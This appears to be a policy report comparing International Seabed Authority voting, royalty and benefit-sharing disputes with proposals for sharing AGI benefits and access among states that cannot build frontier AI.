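The three-vote veto still matters because members know how a vote would turn out. If a single state objected, the Council's president could threaten to call a vote, and that state might well give way. The threat would not work against France, Germany and South Korea together, because they could defeat the proposal through the investors' chamber. The lack of recorded vetoes is so only weak evidence that the veto is unimportant. Outsiders also cannot tell how often it has influenced a result, since members settle the hardest decisions in private. In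 July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members and observers were dismayed that the Council adopted several decisions in the last hour of its meeting without having discussed them in open session.

The search for consensus can also delay decisions that developing countries want. In July 2025 the Council agreed to start setting up the Economic Planning Commission, which is to advise on the harm to mineral exporters, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025). A year later members had a draft decision on how to elect the commission. They spent the last day of the session negotiating in private but did not reach agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026). South Africa, speaking for the African Group, expressed "profound regret" at another postponement.

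The treaty does not require consensus to elect this commission, so the Council could have voted. Developing states held exactly two thirds of the seats, the share they would have needed, though a small chamber could still have blocked them. The African Group asked for a place on the agenda in March 2027 and enough time to finish, rather than a vote.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

The rule that Nauru invoked in June 2021 comes from the 1994 Agreement. It was a concession to investors, who feared that a hostile majority would delay mining by not writing the regulations. Nauru, a developing country with about 12,000 people, was the first government to use the rule, and did so on behalf of NORI, the company it sponsored.

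If the Council misses the deadline for finishing the regulations, it must still consider and provisionally approve any pending application, based on the Convention, the Agreement and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

The two years ended on 9 July 2023. Nothing happened automatically, because NORI had not applied. The Council, meeting in Kingston that month, set a new target of adopting the regulations in 2025. It agreed that if an application arrived earlier, it would decide at its next meeting how the rule applied. It also stated that commercial mining should not take place without regulations.

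The rule remained in force after that statement, so a company could still apply and argue that the Council had to approve its plan provisionally. Opponents would answer that the Council cannot meet its duty to protect the marine environment without environmental standards to apply. NORI's parent, The Metals Company, had planned to test this argument with an application in June 2025, but it turned to the American government instead.

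The Council missed the 2025 target too. It has worked on the regulations since 2014, and in July 2026 it postponed further negotiation until March 2027. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation organisation, told Mongabay that nobody had said they were ready to adopt the rules that year. Delegates had not agreed how to share the revenue, and some disagreed about whether the rules would cover only nodules or all three kinds of deposit.

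Nauru sped up work on the regulations by invoking the two-year rule in 2021. The Council had a single consolidated draft by March 2024, finished a second reading in July 2025 and was working from a third revision a year later. But Nauru told the Assembly in 2026 that after five years it still had no deadline for the result. Although a government can start the two-year period on its own, a single government can also prevent the regulations from being adopted.

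### The election of 2024

On 2 August 2024 the Assembly elected Leticia Carvalho Secretary-General by secret ballot, 79 votes to 34. Brazil had nominated Carvalho, an oceanographer and former regulator of its offshore oil industry. Her opponent, Michael Lodge, was a British lawyer who had held the post since 2017 and wanted a third term. Kiribati had nominated him.

This is the clearest case of the Assembly's majority deciding something important. Only 47 of the Authority's members in 2026 came from outside the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups, so at least 32 of Carvalho's 79 votes came from those three regions. But developing countries had nominated both candidates, so the result was not a victory of poor countries over rich ones, and the secret ballot does not reveal how each government voted.

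Carvalho has used the post actively, for example by writing to contractors about possible breaches and proposing the request for an advisory opinion. But a Secretary-General cannot make members agree to proposals, and the Assembly postponed the request.

The Assembly also tries to avoid voting, except in elections. At the 2024 session Chile proposed a dialogue on a general policy to protect the marine environment. China, Saudi Arabia and the African Group said that the draft was unclear and that the Council should decide such matters. Chile's delegate thought most states supported the proposal but withdrew it. A year later the proposal failed to win consensus for the third session in a row. The African Group's members have more than a quarter of the votes in the Assembly, yet they wanted to leave the matter to the Council, where three investors can block a decision. In this case they cared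 more about their objections to the proposal than about the Assembly's powers.

The African Group lost a similar disagreement in July 2026, over whether to start a review of the whole seabed system. The Convention requires the Assembly to conduct one every five years, but the last was a decade ago. The Group and 18 other states supported starting a review, while China, Japan, India and Russia wanted to finish the mining regulations first. The Assembly postponed the question until 2027. Neither treaty gives any of these four states a veto in the Assembly, but its custom of deciding by consensus allowed them to block the review.

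Unpaid contributions reduce the majority further. A member loses its vote if it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not have paid. The Finance Committee reported in July 2026 that 49 members were two or more years in arrears, including six that had never paid. If all 49 were developing countries and had lost their votes, about 72 of the 122 states still able to vote would be developing countries, a comfortable majority but ten short of two thirds. China asked for allowances for states with good reasons for not paying, so that developing countries could participate fairly, and the Assembly adopted a procedure for considering requests for such allowances.

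### The extension of NORI's contract

NORI's exploration contract was due to expire in July 2026. The Legal and Technical Commission found that NORI met the criteria for an extension and recommended one, although NORI's parent company was seeking American permits and the Authority's inquiry was still open.

The Council discussed the recommendation on 20 July, together with applications from a German and a Chinese contractor. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported these positions on NORI:

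- Nauru and Tonga supported the extension. Nauru said that decisions about contractors should follow established rules rather than negotiations still in progress.
- Brazil and Mexico accepted it but wanted to keep it separate from the question of compliance. Brazil said that approval was no judgement on whether NORI had complied.
- France, Germany, Spain, Monaco, Greece, Ireland and Switzerland said that approval must not limit what the Authority could do after the investigation. Costa Rica, Panama and Chile agreed.
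- Costa Rica and Chile added that the Authority should consider a contractor's record, including its good faith, when it extends a contract.
- The African Group said that the extension neither settled the investigation nor proved a breach, and asked for a legal opinion on the court's recent orders.
- Greenpeace questioned whether NORI had acted in good faith. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, another observer, called for a moratorium.

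The members that objected expressed reservations, and only observers opposed the extension outright. The Council granted all three extensions in identical decisions that included none of these reservations. NORI can keep exploring for another five years, with exclusive rights under the Authority's system, and can apply to mine.

Nauru therefore got what it wanted without a vote. The experts had recommended it, and two days earlier the court had told the Authority and NORI not to aggravate their dispute. Nauru's critics could have withheld consensus, but they would have had to explain why NORI should lose its contract before the investigation had found anything.

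### Sponsors, opponents and exporters

Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati and the Cook Islands have sponsored exploration and hope to earn money from it. Other Pacific states, among them Palau, Fiji and Vanuatu, want to delay mining. Palau and Fiji began an alliance for a moratorium in June 2022, a year after Nauru invoked the two-year rule, and Nauru's haste probably helped them recruit members.

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They included developed countries such as France, Germany and Switzerland, and developing countries such as Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama. Several African states had recently joined them, including Madagascar, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo. Supporters of a pause argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea ecosystems to judge the damage from mining, some of which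 may be irreversible. Nauru replied that neither treaty provides for a moratorium, and that caution does not justify an indefinite ban.

The 46 members are a little over a quarter of the membership, far too few to pass a moratorium in the Assembly. They do not need one while the regulations are unfinished, because France, Germany, Brazil, Costa Rica and Mauritius all sat on the 2026 Council, and any of them could block the regulations by formally objecting. Supporters of mining cannot force a decision, except perhaps through the disputed two-year rule.

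Countries that mine the same metals on land have a commercial reason to prefer delay, but their positions differ. Chile supports a pause and wants environmental safeguards at least as strict as those for mines on land. Zimbabwe and several other states asked the Authority to set up the Economic Planning Commission promptly. Spain and Russia wanted it in place before the Council considers the first application to mine, while China wanted it set up together with the regulations.

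Members of the African Group hold most of these interests. Uganda told the Assembly that the regulations should make mining possible rather than postpone it indefinitely, while the Republic of the Congo said that rushing would be a historical error. Malawi supports a pause, but it joined Uganda in asking for a system that benefits states with no contracts and no companies to sponsor. The Group can agree on strengthening the Enterprise, setting up the Economic Planning Commission and dividing revenue fairly, but agreeing on whether mining should begin is much harder.

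In the 1970s developing countries could promise each faction something in one treaty package. The Authority now has to decide on contracts and regulations, and a decision to begin mining would help some developing countries at the expense of others.

### The proposed royalty

According to the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), the Authority's revenue is expected to consist of royalties and other payments by mining contractors. Discussion has started from the royalty in a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Authority. Contractors would pay 2 per cent of the value of the metals they recover in the first five years of commercial production and 6 per cent afterwards. A mine recovering metal worth $1 billion a year would pay $20 million a year at first and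 $60 million a year later.

A royalty on value is easier to check than a share of profits, which a company can reduce by reporting higher costs. It also brings in money even when the mine makes a loss. The low early rate helps investors recover their costs, but it postpones most of the benefit to everyone else.

Governments are also negotiating an equalisation measure, a further payment meant to stop seabed miners from having a tax advantage over miners on land. Some want contractors to pay for environmental damage too, but delegates disagree about whether anyone can yet put a price on it.

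The Authority could not distribute all of this income. Under the proposals before its Finance Committee, the money would first cover administrative costs, then fund the Enterprise and assist developing countries that suffer losses in their mining exports. Only the remainder would be available for sharing, and no country is guaranteed a minimum payment.

### Formulas for dividing the remainder

The Finance Committee took up the rules for sharing revenue in 2018, according to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*. Its studies have sought a formula for calculating each state's "equitable" share as a percentage. A 2022 study by the Authority compared several formulas based on population, national income and vulnerability.

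A simple formula of this kind gives each state a score and then divides the money in proportion to the scores:

score = population × (average income ÷ the state's income per head)^e

The exponent e sets how much the formula favours the poor. Suppose two countries have equal populations, but people in one earn three times as much as people in the other. If e is 0, income has no effect and each country gets half. If e is 1, the poorer country gets three quarters.

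Dale Squires, an American economist, proposed a more elaborate version in an April 2025 report to the Finance Committee. His proposal draws on ideas about equality of opportunity, under which a fair division compensates states for disadvantages they did not choose. Its weights shift some of the money from high-income states towards poorer ones, using an index that measures vulnerability in several ways.

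The most detailed estimate of what countries would receive is in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, by Harvey Mpoto Bombaka, an international lawyer in Brasília, and Ben Tippet, an economist at King's College London. Greenpeace International (2026) commissioned and published the study. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, and the study recommends a moratorium. However, its main inputs are the MIT royalty, the Squires formula and an academic paper that used the MIT model to estimate revenue from two nodule mines.

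Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet assume that three nodule mines open in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between 2028 and 2030 and three more from 2031. They calculate the royalty, subtract $13 million a year for administration and a quarter of the royalty to compensate exporters, and share out the rest using the Squires formula. The table gives their results in millions of 2018 dollars a year. A 2018 dollar was worth about $1.28 in 2025.

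| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of metal | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalties to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left to share | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Brazil | 2.3 | 12.2 | 23.6 |
| Nigeria | 1.9 | 9.9 | 19.2 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Average African state | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Average Pacific island state | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

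The Squires formula, as Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet apply it, does not favour the poorest countries much. Algeria would receive 1.2 per cent of the money and Uganda 0.7 per cent, although each has nearly 50 million people and Ugandans are far poorer. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet say the formula's weights change only a very small part of the distribution.

### What the Democratic Republic of the Congo would receive

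The Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Zaire, was one of the countries that feared seabed mining most in the 1970s. Its payment in a typical year after 2036 would come from this calculation:

1. Six mines sell metal worth $16,050 million, and the Authority takes 6 per cent, or $963 million.
2. Administration costs $13 million, and a quarter of the royalty, about $241 million, goes to compensation. That leaves $709 million.
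3. The country's share is 1.28 per cent, or $9.1 million.

That is about eight cents for each of its roughly 110 million people. In 2025 prices the total would be $11.6 million.

The country could lose much more than it gained. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, told the Assembly about a consultants' report on how seabed mining would affect land-based producers. According to the consultants, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa, Indonesia and the Philippines each risk losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. Losses on land could reach $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, and the Authority could not pay compensation and still have money left to share.

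The two sets of figures come from different models, so the exact difference between them is unreliable, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion is fairly safe. The $241 million set aside for compensation would not cover losses of even $100 million in each of the four countries, and the benefit-sharing payments would add little.

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet's scenario is optimistic in some ways. A mine is unlikely to open in 2028, because the Council has not finished the rules, and they themselves expect few exploration projects to become mines. Their figures also leave out the cost of the Enterprise and any repayment of members' past contributions. The $13 million for administration is close to the Authority's present budget of about $15 million a year, but the Authority would probably need more if it had to inspect six working mines.

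They also leave out the equalisation measure, which could raise the total. If the measure doubled the Authority's income, the Congolese payment would rise to about $18 million in 2018 dollars, or 17 cents a person, which is still small for a large country.

The study's estimate that mining companies would keep 98 per cent of the revenue at first refers to sales, before the companies have paid for ships, energy, processing or wages. Profits cannot be reliably estimated, according to the study. Tippet nonetheless told King's College London that private firms would secure the overwhelming majority of the value. Sales figures cannot support that conclusion, because a company that sells $100 of metal and spends $95 producing it keeps only $5. Many contractors are also governments or state-backed companies rather than private firms.

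The Authority's own reports do not contradict the main finding. According to Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, the Authority acknowledged in its 2022 study that the money left for sharing might be limited, uncertain and late. Squires asked how to divide a given sum fairly, which is a separate question from whether the sum is large enough to matter.

The choice of formula would still matter a lot to very small states. If the Authority divided the $709 million equally among its members, each would receive about $4.1 million. In the study, the average Pacific island state would get about a ninth of that amount, and Nigeria would get about five times as much. Equal shares would treat every state the same, as equal votes do, but populous developing countries would have good reason to object.

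### The Common Heritage Fund

The proposed Common Heritage Fund would avoid many tiny payments by pooling the money and spending it on research, training and other programmes, mainly for developing countries. A management board would oversee the fund, with a scientific committee and an audit body. In July 2025 the Assembly asked the Secretariat to develop the idea as "one of the possible ways" to distribute revenue (quoted in the International Seabed Authority's paper on the fund).

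The argument for pooling is strongest for the smallest states. A Pacific government could do little with $50,000 a year, but a fund with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars could pay for research ships, laboratories and university places for several countries to share. Ghana, Trinidad and Tobago, and Antigua and Barbuda welcomed the concept note in 2026 as a basis for discussion.

The main objection is that governments would have to apply for money that the Convention treats as belonging to everyone. The Pew Charitable Trusts warned the Assembly that applying could feel very different from receiving a share by right. States with experienced officials would probably write the best applications, while those with the greatest need might struggle to apply at all. A board would also choose the priorities, so members would have another body to compete for seats on.

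Costa Rica complained that the discussion had left out the alternatives. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and others joined it in asking the Authority to study every option and settle the rules before mining begins. The Assembly told the Finance Committee to continue its work and present it to the Council in 2027. The committee's chair promised a comparison of the fund with direct payments. The rules for any system will need consensus in the Council, so even the states that expect to receive least will have to agree.

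### Gains from votes and from consensus

The election of the Secretary-General in 2024 is the only major gain that clearly came from developing countries' votes in the Assembly. Even in that election, they were divided and probably had help from European states.

Developing countries have gained more from consensus, which has let states that oppose mining delay the regulations and has given small governments a part in writing them. Whether the delay is a gain depends on the country. It protects countries that export metals and suits Palau, but it has cost Nauru years of possible income and given its contractor a reason to seek permission to mine from the United States.

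Developing countries have received no revenue or compensation, and the Enterprise still cannot mine. The veto that investors gained in 1994 explains little of this, because there has been no mining to tax and the relevant rules already needed consensus under the 1982 text. The 1994 Agreement is more clearly responsible for the weak position of exporters, since it postponed the Economic Planning Commission and ended any claim on members' contributions. If mining begins soon, countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo could lose tax revenue before the Authority has a body to assess the loss or enough money to compensate for it.

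## Sharing the benefits of AGI with states that cannot build it

Developing countries have waited more than fifty years for income from minerals that legally belong to mankind as a whole. States that cannot develop the most capable AI themselves have no comparable legal claim to anyone's models. Ownership is also more concentrated in AI than it ever was in seabed mining. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles every year.

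### Votes, money and access

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the options by what the builders would share. They could share three things: resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; or money from profits and taxes. The report notes that builders may have selfish reasons to share, such as winning allies and customers or persuading other states to accept safety rules.

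Other writers would add votes, usually in a joint project through which several governments develop AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a tentative plan from a research organisation, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. Votes would follow shares in the project:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- Eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
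- Later investors could buy 23 per cent, though companies among them would get no votes.
- All countries "in good standing" would divide the last 10 per cent. To qualify, a country outside the project must mainly refrain from training frontier models without permission and from attacking members.

The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent, just enough to make any decision without the support of a government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In the Authority's Council, by contrast, eleven developing states can at least block a decision.

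The plan borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to want one vote each. The first agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

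The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, would have allowed only one international body to develop advanced AI, with its members sharing the benefits. Like Article 140 of the Convention, the proposal called for equitable sharing but left the size of each share to later bargaining.

Forethought's plan is more precise about money. It divides half of the 10 per cent equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project pays out $100 billion in profit in one year and all 193 members of the United Nations qualify. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's payment would come from this calculation:

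1. The equal half is $5 billion, so each country gets about $26 million.
2. The country has about 1.3 per cent of the world's people, which brings it about $67 million of the other $5 billion.
3. The total is $93 million, or 85 cents a person.

That is about eight times what six seabed mines might bring the country in a typical year. Nauru would also get $26 million, which is more than $2,000 for each of its roughly 12,000 people.

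But profits may be slow to arrive. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI companies' borrowing far exceeds their earnings, and Forethought wants its project to pay for much larger training runs than companies would undertake. Like a royalty on the value of metal, a payment based on sales or use would start sooner and be easier to check than a share of profits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxes on AI use that would benefit countries with and without advanced chips. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so counting them measures use.

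AI companies could also voluntarily adopt the proposed Windfall Clause, promising in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the clause as an example of deliberate sharing, as opposed to leaving distribution to the market.

States that cannot build AGI have to weigh any payment against what they may lose from it. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could erode many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. Those countries would be in a similar position to Zaire in the 1970s, when a new source of supply threatened its exports. A payment of 85 cents per person would replace only a small share of the lost wages.

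Access may be the cheapest benefit for builders to share. Forethought's plan offers countries in good standing cheap, restricted access to the project's models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced systems to underserved societies. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's present course could leave billions of people without meaningful access to its benefits.

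Access to an AI model helps only people who are online. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. Okolo and Raji use "global majority" to mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They object that these countries depend on systems designed for other places and have little part in writing the rules. Cheaper access would not address that objection, which resembles Bedjaoui's case for a law of participation.

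Writers on AI have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. Neither Forethought essay discusses the seabed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists models that scholars have used for AI institutions, including bodies for aviation, climate science, particle physics and arms control, but not the Authority. The comparison that follows is therefore this report's own.

### Three lessons a government could draw

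A state that cannot build AGI could conclude that it should insist on votes early. The Group of 77 won its majority before anyone could mine, and in 1994 it had that majority to trade. Waiting could be worse with AI. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a possible future in which an economy run by AGI no longer needs labour or resources from poorer regions. A government that takes this seriously should bargain while others still want something from it. But the industrial states stayed out of the treaty whose voting rules they disliked, and the owners of AI could do the same.

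Another government might decide to give up votes in return for an enforceable right to money or access. Developing countries gave up a good deal of control in 1994 without getting a payment schedule. On this reading, their mistake was to accept a promise of "equitable sharing" instead of demanding amounts, dates and penalties.

Forethought's plan comes closer to such a bargain, since it gives percentages. But the project would decide which countries are in good standing, and countries outside it would have no vote on that. The draft treaty also promises them a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which is no more definite than the Convention. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a builder withdraws benefits that a country has planned around, the country may end up more dependent and vulnerable than before.

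The remaining lesson is to satisfy the states that can build AGI first and bring in other states later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this approach for safety, though not for sharing profits. Its executive council would start with only the United States and China, and could admit other states with power or leverage over AI. The evidence from the seabed is mixed, since the concessions of 1994 brought in nearly all the industrial states but not the United States.

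Intelsat supports it better, because there the builder's share of the votes fell over time. This happened partly because the 1964 agreements required the members to negotiate new ones, whereas the 1994 Agreement abolished the review conference. All parties to the Intelsat talks also expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

Forethought's plan for AGI copies the temporary first stage, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. That timing is risky for everyone except the builder. Forethought acknowledges in its study of Intelsat that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. Five years after AGI, the builder might have little reason to negotiate, so states that cannot build AGI would do better to demand new terms at a fixed date before it arrives.

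### Common nodules and private models

The Convention settles who owns the nodules, but nothing similar exists for AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) observes that the market approach treats data, models and computing power as private goods that owners exchange under contract. A state that cannot build AGI therefore has to ask companies to give up something they own, whereas the Group of 77 could tell miners that they were taking something that was not theirs.

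A state that cannot build AGI could try to base an ownership claim on training data, since developers trained the leading models on the writing and images of much of humanity. But people and publishers, not governments, produced that material. Countries where few people are online also contributed little of it, so dividing the proceeds by contribution would favour rich countries.

The Group's better argument, that states without the technology had no protection except a vote, applies at least as strongly to AI. Seabed mining could hurt a few metal exporters, while AGI could affect almost every industry in every country.

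Timing is another difference. In 1994 governments were bargaining over an industry that nobody expected for at least fifteen years, whereas the companies trying to build AGI already have products and customers. They have not yet built AGI in Forethought's demanding sense, which is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A company needed to have spent $30 million to count as a pioneer investor in the seabed, while American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025 alone, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

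In one respect, this helps states that cannot build AGI. A treaty could start payments in the year it took effect, and negotiators could use companies' accounts, rather than forecasts like Mero's, to estimate what a levy of 2 per cent would raise.

But owners will defend their property harder once they know what it is worth. A company that doubts it will ever make enormous profits can sign a Windfall Clause at little expected cost, and that cost rises as its prospects improve. Early promises are also easy to abandon, as the Reagan administration showed when it tried to withdraw Kissinger's offer of help for the Enterprise. A pledge made before AGI would need to bind the company's later owners and its government's later leaders.

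### What non-building states can offer

Seabed miners want many governments to recognise their title to a site, which gave the Group of 77 its main bargaining asset. AI developers do not need such recognition, because they keep their models on their own servers and sell the use of them. States that cannot build AGI therefore have no direct equivalent of that asset and need something else to offer or withhold.

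Customers are the most obvious possible source of bargaining power for states that cannot build AGI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies places that have no leading developer but can use their markets, regional influence or regulation to affect how companies deploy models. India or Brazil could plausibly set conditions for selling AI to their citizens, but a small, poor country that tried might lose the service. It would have more bargaining power as part of a bloc. The African Union's 55 members already have a common AI strategy, though it is not binding.

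Some states that cannot build AGI can offer electricity and land for data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. A country that hosts the centres in America's place gains physical control over the machines, which voting power alone does not provide. It would still depend on foreign suppliers for replacement chips, and the American government has restricted chip exports since 2022.

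Minerals are probably a weaker bargaining asset than they look, as de Soto's failed attempt to form a copper cartel suggests. If companies start to mine the seabed, cobalt exporters will have less to bargain with in any negotiation over AI.

Developers need data in local languages to serve customers in Nigeria or Indonesia, and Okolo and Raji report that systems trained on Western data often work poorly elsewhere. That gives governments a reason to charge for public records and archives. But a government cannot take these back after a company has copied them, so it can use this leverage only once with each buyer.

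Legitimacy is another source of bargaining power for states that cannot build AGI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically able states with credible institutions can mediate between them and certify what each has done. Few of the poorest states have those institutions. In the case of Intelsat, developing countries more broadly had leverage, because the United States wanted to win them over during the Cold War and needed their agreement on radio frequencies, which an international body allotted by one vote per country.

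For AGI, the closest equivalent to recognising a miner's title may be a promise not to host developers who are evading limits on dangerous AI. Those limits will not work if a developer can move its servers to a country that has not accepted them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, suggests that this may be the strongest argument for including more states, because an effective regime has to be global. Like recognition of title, each country's promise is most valuable when almost every other country has made it too, so a large bloc would have something to bargain with.

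Forethought's plan would pay for such promises with its 10 per cent. How much a promise is worth to the builders depends on how many countries could realistically shelter a frontier project. As long as such a project needs huge numbers of scarce chips, a promise from Malawi is worth little. It would be worth more if developers learned to train dangerous systems on modest equipment.

The states with the greatest leverage are mostly rich. Forethought notes that the United States relies on Taiwan and the Netherlands for irreplaceable parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought's plan therefore makes the Netherlands a founding member, but it leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely. The Group of 77 has no asset comparable to the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

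### Copies and open weights

A company that removes a nodule leaves one fewer for everyone else, but anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them without taking them from their owner. Sharing could therefore be far cheaper for AI than for minerals. AI would not need an equivalent of the seabed's reserved areas, because both sides can have the whole model.

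Some developers already publish their models' weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release its weights that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, the full memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most governments could afford that much equipment, but serving a whole population would take far more, so computing power would still be scarce even if every model were free. Garrido-Merchán similarly points out that copying a model leaves the original intact, but people compete for the means to host and run it.

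Open models also trail the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. On a simulated company network, it completed the full attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The test measured only one kind of skill, with the closed models' safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence of the gap in medicine or teaching. A state that uses open weights gets a capable system, though not the best, and can keep running it without anyone's permission.

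China might forbid its companies to publish the weights of future models, and states that cannot build their own have no treaty right to them. But nobody can easily recall weights that people have already downloaded, so this kind of access is more secure than a promise to share.

Easy copying also makes compulsory transfer harder to obtain. Under the compulsory licences of the 1982 text, giving one more operator a ship design would have threatened nobody, but a licence for model weights would hand over the whole product, and one leak could make it available to everyone. Dennis and colleagues note that wider access may also spread dangerous capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. Builders could therefore cite public safety as well as profit when refusing to share their weights, and governments would often struggle to tell which was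 the real reason.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Most people use the leading closed models through the developer's own service, which the American government can quickly interrupt, as it showed in June 2026. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

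According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, but it disagreed that this justified a recall. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

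On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it weakens the case for trading votes for access. Foreign customers lost the service even though the company wanted to keep providing it, and most had no contractual remedy. At first, allies lost access too. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

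American customers lost access to the models too, which probably added to the pressure to restore it. If companies learn to sort their users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners and put much less domestic pressure on the government that issues it.

The United States had already tried to ration computing power by country. A January 2025 rule gave eighteen close allies preferred access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other states and shut out those under arms embargoes. The next administration cancelled it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The capped countries had no vote on the rule or its cancellation.

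Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine several protections: negotiating access guarantees, running models on computers they control, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbours. They compare AI with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own Galileo system despite its alliance with the United States, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. Most states that cannot build AGI lack the billions that Europe could spend on a substitute, so they need either a regional partner or a guarantee that the builder cannot cancel just by sending a letter.

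### A framework through the United Nations

Only a treaty between governments could provide such a guarantee, because a contract with a company does not bind the state that regulates it. The United Nations is the obvious place for states that cannot build AGI to ask for a treaty, since each has a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI for development and on helping countries build their own capacity, and has decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the Dialogue could host talks on benefit sharing.

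The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations. The organisation is based in China, whose government has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Support for broad membership therefore comes from one of the two main builders as well as from states with no AI industry. China has an interest in a forum where the United States can be outvoted. This gives other states good reason to ask what China would share, though not to refuse the offer.

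In October 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?* still described the vast majority of states as not directly involved in much of the international discussion. It credited India with emphasising the distribution of benefits when it hosted the AI safety summit.

The moratorium of 1969 showed that a majority in the General Assembly cannot bind the states that disagree. A resolution declaring AGI a common heritage would not bind them either, and companies would already own the models. The resolution could still serve as a starting point, as resolution 2749 did for the Convention, if the builders later agreed to negotiate from it.

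### An AGI board with the Council's voting rule

Suppose those negotiations succeed, and governments create an AGI board with 36 seats. Four seats go to the states that own the most computing power, and these states form a chamber. The board uses the Council's 1994 voting rule.

With everyone voting, 24 votes carry a proposal unless three of the four computing states vote against it. Those three could stop each of the following, even if the other 33 members were in favour:

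- reserving 5 per cent of members' computing power for non-building states;
- charging a levy of 2 per cent on sales of AI;
- requiring 90 days' notice before a government cuts off another country's access;
- suspending a training run that inspectors consider dangerous.

Without the chamber, the three would need ten allies.

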